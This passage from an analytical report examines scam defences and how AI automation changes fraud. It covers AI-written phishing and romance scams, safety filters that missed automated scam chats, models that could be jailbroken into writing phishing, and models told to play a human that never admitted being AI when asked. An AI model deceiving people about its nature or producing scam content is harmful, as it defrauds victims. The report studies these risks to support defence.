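A rising count of blocked messages does not by itself show better protection, because the count also rises when there is more fraud or when fraudsters send more to make up for blocking. Suppose a gang wants 100,000 scam texts to arrive and a phone company blocks 90% of the gang's texts. The gang sends a million, and the company reports 900,000 blocked. If the company improves its filter to 95% and the gang sends two million, the company reports 1.9 million blocked, more than twice as many, but 100,000 still arrive. If extra texts were expensive,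 the gang would send fewer and the better filter would protect people.

Counts also give every item equal weight. Purchase scams made up 69% of Britain's authorised payment scams in the first half of 2026 but about a fifth of the losses, while investment fraud caused 40% of the losses with far fewer cases. A team could therefore report a high count by removing thousands of fake shops while doing nothing about investment fraud.

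Estimates of money saved are better than counts, but they need a credible estimate of what the losses would otherwise have been. The specialist police unit that British banks fund reported saving £273 million in 2025, four times its figure for 2024. Total losses also rose in 2025. Both can be true, but they don't show how much larger the losses would have been without the unit.

### Cutting off the money

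*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues, traced how email spammers made money and found that the banks processing their payments were a better target than websites or accounts. The researchers collected three months of spam, followed its links to the websites and the companies hosting them, and made more than 100 purchases of advertised medicines, software and replica goods. Each completed card payment revealed which bank handled the seller's money. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in these trades.

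Sellers could replace a blocked domain in minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a lost bank took longer and cost more, because the seller had to find another that would accept a risky customer. The study therefore suggested that pressure on a few banks could hurt sellers more than removing thousands of websites.

*Priceless*, a 2012 follow-up by Damon McCoy and colleagues, observed this pressure in practice over two years. Brand owners made test purchases, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card networks, which pressed the bank to close the account. Some sellers could no longer take cards, and some closed. Others found new banks and screened their customers to keep out test buyers, which also lost them honest orders. The researchers had no randomised comparison, but they measured whether sellers could still collect money, which is a much closer measure of harm than a count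 of blocked emails.

Mule accounts have weakened this approach. The spammers sold goods to willing buyers and needed business accounts that accepted cards. Authorised payment scams use ordinary bank transfers, so almost any personal account will do. UK Finance counted 12,438 money mules that its members disrupted in 2025, far more than the handful of banks the spammers relied on in 2011. Banks also have to act quickly to recover the money, and in the first year of Britain's refund scheme they recovered only 16% of the money in refundable claims.

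Receiving accounts may still be more concentrated at certain firms than the number of mules suggests. Before the refund scheme, the British firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the lowest. The firms with the highest rates then had the largest falls. Making the receiving firm pay half of each refund seems to have put pressure on these few firms, as the card networks did with the spammers' banks, but without the need for test purchases.

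Cryptocurrency lets victims send money that no bank can call back, often from an account in their own name. But victims usually have to buy the currency at an exchange, which can delay a suspicious purchase. In Singapore, Tether, Ethereum and USD Coin accounted for 95.3% of the cryptocurrency that scam victims lost in the first half of 2026. The companies that issue Tether and USD Coin can freeze them, but nobody can freeze Ethereum's own currency. A freeze works only if the warning arrives before the fraudster exchanges the coins for something else.

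### A trial that could settle the question

A bank could test a tool such as Scam Signal by using the phone company's reply for a randomly chosen half of its customers at first and extending it to the rest later. Both halves would face the same fraudsters, adverts and economic conditions, so a difference in losses would be due to the tool.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in the number of scams, the bank would need roughly 1,500 scams in the half without the tool. Britain had about 34,700 scam payments a month after the refund scheme began. A bank with a tenth of these payments, 16% of them starting by phone or text, would reach 1,500 in about half a year. Detecting a fall in the money lost would take longer, because a few very large losses can dominate the average.

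An exchange that serves many banks needs a staggered start so that its effect on losses can be measured. For example, 40 banks of equal size could join in groups of ten every six months, in an order decided by lottery. An independent body would collect each bank's losses from a year before the first group joins until 18 months after the last group does, so that slow investment claims have time to appear. It would count customer losses of every kind, including those through cryptocurrency, cash and payments abroad, as well as the legitimate payments that each bank stops.

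Suppose that for every £1 million customers send, losses fall from £120 to £90 at the first ten banks to join the exchange and rise from £120 to £126 at the 30 banks still waiting. If fraud was growing everywhere, the members' losses would also have reached £126 without the exchange, so it saved them £36 per £1 million. If fraudsters instead moved from the members to the waiting banks, the waiting banks' extra losses cancel 60% of the members' savings, because 30 banks each lost £6 more while ten each saved £30.

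The later stages would help distinguish these explanations. Losses at the waiting banks should jump each time another group joins if fraudsters are moving to them, but should keep rising at about the same pace if fraud is growing generally.

Staggering works less well for signals that help everybody. When a platform removes a scam advert because one bank reported it, customers of the banks still waiting also benefit, so the trial would understate the exchange's benefits. If the platform receives more signals than its investigators can handle, it could instead choose at random which ones they look at first, then compare the losses linked to each group. Victims would wait no longer on average than they do now.

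Refund rules are harder to test this way because lawmakers usually want everyone to have the same rights on the same day. Britain started every firm at once, so it lost the chance for a clean comparison. Singapore may have a better opportunity. Its government has proposed a law to extend scam-data sharing to more banks, phone companies, online platforms and cryptocurrency firms, and it could connect them in random order. If it has to connect them one at a time anyway, randomizing the order would take almost no extra effort.

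## What AI automation changes and what AI developers can add

Most of the results so far come from scams in which people wrote the messages and held the conversations. AI can now do much of that work, which weakens some of the defences described above but has little effect on others. The change also gives AI developers, whom most sharing schemes have left out, a view of scams that the other layers lack. Some of the best evidence on how far automation has gone comes from people who worked inside scam compounds.

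### Inside the romance scams

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims of romance scams. Most of the insiders were low-level workers in Southeast Asian compounds, many of them trafficked, and 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They described three stages. A worker contacts strangers in bulk, then builds trust with the promising ones by text over weeks or months. Finally, a senior colleague persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform.

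The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of scripted text and so could be automated. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, a broad claim to base on one division. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described a gang that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Using trafficked workers still cost less than paying for access to a model.

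In a test of whether AI could do that stage, 22 volunteers texted two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

Those percentages represent ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. How easily chance could produce this gap depends on how many people installed both. If all four who followed the human's request also followed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, compared with about 18% if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps, so one may have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months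 of practice and much more at stake. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The study is decent evidence that AI can hold a stranger's trust for a week, but weak evidence that it does so better than a professional scammer.

The researchers also ran 250 automated romance-scam conversations through safety filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. None of the filters identified any of them as a scam. They flagged some, up to 18.8% in OpenAI's case, but for irrelevant reasons, such as mistaking a playful remark for harassment. Two of the filters look for abusive language and also missed every other kind of scam. Meta's caught 97.6% of the tax scams, which contain threats and demands. The early stages of a romance scam consist only of friendly chat, so a filter that reads one message at a time sees no sign of a scam.

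### Experiments with emails and calls

In the phishing experiments, AI roughly matched skilled people. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. The link was clicked by 12% of the control group, 54% of those sent personalised emails from human experts, 54% of those sent fully automated personalised emails, and 56% of those sent emails from AI with human help. The groups had only about 25 people each, but a university study of 9,000 people, summarised in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), also found that AI-written emails worked as well as those of communications professionals.

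In the largest experiment of 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested personalisation by sending messages to 7,700 people (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). Personalised emails had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to Phishing Tackle, a company that sells security training. Previously, scammers mostly reserved personalised messages for finance directors and system administrators.

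Other studies report lower numbers or add conditions. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, of whom 12 clicked at least once. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) points out that a message that is cheap to produce isn't automatically convincing, because a wrong detail about somebody's job can reveal the scam. All of these studies counted clicks or stated intentions, and nobody lost money, so the click rates can't be converted into a rate of successful fraud.

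Evidence on phone calls is thinner. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which automated callers obtained sensitive information from participants at "substantial rates". Researchers have also built software that keeps scammers talking to waste their time. *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates that one such conversation costs $0.10 to $0.30 at the prices of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Automated scam calls would presumably cost about the same.

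### What a cheaper attempt does to the arithmetic

AI's main advantage for a fraudster is therefore cost. A scam pays for itself when the money from the few people who fall for it covers the cost of trying everyone else:

break-even success rate = cost per attempt ÷ (share of attempts that get through × money kept per victim)

Suppose a scammer gets $2,000 from each victim, close to the median reported loss to phone fraud in the United States. If each attempt takes a few minutes of a person's time and costs $2, the scam breaks even at one success in 1,000 attempts. If software makes each attempt for 2 cents, it breaks even at one in 100,000.

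A filter that blocks 90% of the cheap attempts raises the threshold only to one in 10,000, which is still ten times easier for the fraudster to meet than the old threshold with no filter. The filter would have to block 99% to restore the old threshold of one in 1,000. Other measures can raise the threshold faster. The table adds them one at a time, using invented figures.

| Situation | Cost per attempt | Share that gets through | Money kept per victim | Break-even rate |
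|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes each attempt | $2.00 | 100% | $2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Software makes each attempt | $0.02 | 100% | $2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Filters also block 90% | $0.02 | 10% | $2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each phone number also costs $5 and lasts for 50 attempts | $0.12 | 10% | $2,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Banks also stop or recover half the money | $0.12 | 10% | $1,000 | about 1 in 800 |

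At that point, the $5 price of a phone number does more to limit the scam than any filter is likely to do, because the number costs 10 cents per message and the writing costs only 2 cents. Together, the three fairly ordinary defences make the automated scam harder to run profitably than the old manual scam was without them.

The filter is still worth having because it can make a scam unprofitable. A campaign that fools one person in 20,000 loses money at $2 an attempt but earns five times its costs at 2 cents. If the filter blocks 90% of its messages, the campaign loses money even at 2 cents.

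The drop from $2 to 2 cents applies to a single text or email. A romance scam needs weeks of conversation, which is probably why the compounds' managers still found forced labour cheaper. At least one operator has since chosen to use AI for much of this work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their users as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio still hired real people, about one for every three AI personas, mainly for video calls and other things the AI could not do.

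### Defences that weaken and defences that hold

Filters and public advice that rely on clumsy English are becoming less useful, because the scam messages described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) were more engaging and less obviously foreign than traditional ones. Filters that look for known wording have a similar problem because, as Heiding and Lermen note, a fraudster can send every recipient a different text. Grouping robocalls by comparing recordings, as the honeypot studies did, will also be harder if every call has its own script.

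Filters that count messages from one sender work less well when a fraudster can run thousands of slow, separate conversations from many accounts. They still help because many criminals send in bulk. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* describes a network called the Outsider Enterprise that sent 2.5 million texts to Android users in two weeks of May 2026. Users flagged about 55,000 of them, or 2%. Google has sued the network and is working against it with the FBI, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon.

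Limits on accounts, phone numbers and payouts hold up better, because a language model can't produce a SIM card or a bank account and the fraudster has to keep buying them. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* reports that scammers posing as police and labour ministries register Google accounts in bulk, then contact victims through other companies' messaging apps. Charging for accounts, slowing their creation or checking who opens them makes every attempt slower or more expensive, however well a machine writes the messages. Scam Signal also still works, since the bank learns that a customer is on a long call whether the caller is a person or a machine.

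Identity checks are the weak point in this group. Users in a Cambodian network that OpenAI banned had generated images of forged passports and legal notices to fool victims. A bank or phone company that accepts a photograph of a document from a new customer could be fooled the same way. Checking a published record or a physical SIM card is safer than relying on a picture.

### What a developer can see

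A company that runs an AI model sees what its users ask for, often at an earlier stage of a scam than telecoms, email providers, platforms or banks can see. It also sees some activity that the others would not see at all. For example, workers in one Myanmar scam centre used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory beds, and keep accounts, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025).

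| What the developer sees | What it can pass on | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts, translated messages, fake documents | The cover story and typical wording | Platforms, and banks that write warnings for customers |
| Code for websites and apps | Domains and app names | Email providers, telecoms, app stores |
| Contact details in the prompts | Phone numbers and chat-group links | Telecoms and messaging services |
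| The user's account, internet address and payment card | The same details, within the limits of privacy law | Other developers and banks |

The developer can't see the recipients, the payments, or what the user did with a different model. Much of what it does see looks innocent. PYMNTS's *AI Scam Surge Prompts Google to File Lawsuit* reports that members of the Outsider Enterprise allegedly asked Google's Gemini model for ordinary pieces of code, such as a page for redeeming a gift, and then turned the result into a scam site. In the dating-app case, Anthropic could not see the deception inside any one conversation, because the prompts resembled those of a normal companionship app. The fraud was in the advertising and the charges. A developer has to look across accounts to catch this kind of deception.

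Payment details are the least reliable item on the list. Anthropic found that companies that resell access to its models without permission open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and sometimes use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. The name on an account may therefore belong to another victim, and a developer that reported that person to a bank as a suspect could create a false marker like the one that caused Ms A to lose her accounts. Sharing a scam domain carries much less of this risk, and Anthropic published the domains and app names from the dating case so that anyone could block them.

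### Meta, OpenAI and the Cambodian scam centres

In August 2025 Meta announced that it and OpenAI had disrupted a Cambodian scam centre. Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* reports that the scammers used ChatGPT to write opening messages on WhatsApp and then moved people to Telegram. Targets were given small online tasks, such as liking TikTok videos, and eventually had to pay money into the scheme. OpenAI banned accounts that wrote recruitment messages in English, Spanish and Swahili, according to Digital Watch's *WhatsApp scams prompt Meta crackdown*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also reports links between the centre and pyramid schemes and cryptocurrency investments.

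The case involved at least four companies' services before any money moved. Of the two companies that cooperated, OpenAI could see the scripts but not the replies on Telegram, and Meta could see the accounts that sent the messages. The 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts that Meta announced at the same time were its total for all scam centres in the first half of 2025, so that figure can't be used to estimate the size of this one.

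OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a second network, in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at once. OpenAI began to investigate after a lead from WhatsApp, then banned the accounts and passed signals to other companies and the authorities. It also found records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations that seemed to concern detention and escape attempts. This evidence could be more useful to the police than any web address.

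OpenAI thinks the Poipet network may have dealt with hundreds of targets but could not verify the losses. Nobody has measured whether the bans saved anyone money. The scammers often start again with slightly different methods. After WhatsApp closed one gang's fake investment groups, the gang told its targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

AI developers also catch political campaigns, which the Industry Accord does not cover. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that had placed almost 100 articles under false names (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)). The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and OpenAI usually did not see them create the propaganda itself. A filter that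 looked only for false political content would have missed most of the Russian operators' activity.

### Sharing between developers

AI developers have a reason to share information with one another because some criminals use models from several companies. The dating-app studio used Anthropic's models for conversation and other companies' models for images and for suggesting replies to its human workers. Anthropic passed the details to those companies, and to Apple and Google because the apps had gone through their stores. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator also used more than one model.

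Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. The agreement concentrates on risks to public safety and national security, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. Ordinary fraud is not a priority, although members could presumably use the same channel to warn each other about a customer who is using several companies' models to run scams.

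The Forum would still be the wrong place to share most fraud signals. Several members run email services or social platforms as well as AI models, but none is a phone company or a bank, the companies that can block a number or a payment. It would be more useful for developers to send scam domains and phone numbers to a wider pool such as the Global Signal Exchange. Maxwell's survey found that companies that mainly develop AI are missing from such pools. Adding them would be inexpensive and carry little antitrust risk.

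### Do the developers matter?

Sceptics can point out that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing how it is used. Google Threat Intelligence Group concedes that there are "no direct mitigations" to stop criminals from building their own AI tools. Writing scam messages does not require the best model available. The experiment with 22 volunteers used commercial models that companies have long since replaced, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are almost certainly good enough for the same work.

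Attackers also get access to commercial models through resellers and theft. Resellers supplied the dating-app studio, and Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that Google has seen attackers steal access to paid AI services. An account that a developer bans may be one of thousands that a reseller has in stock. Fraudsters turned away by one developer could also try another, because some models are more likely to help than others. When Heiding and Lermen tested six models in 2025, GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help with phishing, and every other model complied at least 70% of the time with at least one simple approach.

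Criminals have nevertheless kept using commercial services. All 34 of the later insiders used ChatGPT, although open-weight models were already free to download. A hosted service is easier to use than a model the user has to install and maintain, and convenience matters to a compound with hundreds of poorly trained workers. As long as criminals keep using these services, developers will see information that helps other layers, as they did in the Cambodian cases.

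According to the interviews, managers told their workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. If scam gangs already choose their models by who might be watching, well-publicised bans by American companies might push some of them towards models they run themselves. Developers could sometimes delay a ban long enough to watch the network and warn the banks, though every extra day gives the gang time to find more victims.

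Heiding and Lermen want governments to make monitoring compulsory and suggest that developers could be liable for losses that result from inadequate safeguards. Liability would give developers a reason to spend more on preventing scams, as refunds seem to have done for British banks. But it would be hard to apply, because few victims could prove which model wrote a text message, whereas a bank knows which account received the money. It also would not affect scammers who use open-weight models. Requiring developers to look for scams and share what they find would be easier to enforce, and it would apply where developers can see how their models are used.

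AI developers are probably more useful as a source of leads than as gatekeepers. They can also help the people scammers contact. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. The company's own estimate counts questions, so it doesn't show how many of the people who asked would otherwise have paid.

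### Honest machines that call and pay

Personal AI agents, which can phone businesses, write emails and buy things for their users, create a different difficulty because much of what they do looks like fraud. Suppose a bank customer asks an agent to find a plumber. The agent rings eight numbers in ten minutes with an artificial voice, agrees a price, and pays a deposit to somebody the customer has never paid before. The phone company sees short automated calls, and the bank sees a new payee and an unfamiliar device. If either blocks everything that seems automated, it will block a growing number of honest customers.

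Asking a caller whether it is a machine is not a reliable way to identify an AI. Gressel and colleagues instructed three leading models to play a human character, then asked them that question 300 times, and the models never disclosed that they were AI. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may behave better, but a fraudster can always choose a model that gives a false answer.

It would be better for the company that runs the agent to vouch for it, as a phone company signs a call. A useful credential would show the recipient that a machine is acting, which company is responsible for it, and what its user has allowed it to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies this idea to purchases with a signed record of what the user wants to buy. A bank could then allow a deposit of up to £100 to a plumber and stop a transfer of £8,000 to the same account.

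Call signing doesn't yet show whether a person or a program is speaking, even when a call gets the top grade, A. Phone companies could add that information to the signed token, but the token is lost on older phone links that can't carry it. Companies that provide AI agents would also need to check their customers, or fraudsters would obtain genuine credentials, as they now obtain genuine phone numbers.

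The credential has the same weakness as early call signing. Fraudsters won't label their software, so a label helps to recognise honest agents, but a missing label proves very little until most honest agents have one. The credential could also compromise users' privacy, because a record of every call and payment an agent makes would reveal a great deal about its user. The recipient usually needs to know only that some identifiable company can trace the user if something goes wrong.

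Scammers may also deceive the agent instead of its owner, for example with a fake shop that only software is likely to visit. Several defences are designed for human targets. Scam Signal would show no phone call, no person would read a warning on the bank's payment screen, and a 12-hour delay helps only if somebody looks at the account in the meantime. It is also unclear whether the EU's new refund rule for bank impersonation would cover a customer whose agent was deceived. A simple precaution would be to hold the agent's first payment to any new payee until its owner approves it, and to send the request directly to the owner so that the agent cannot answer it.
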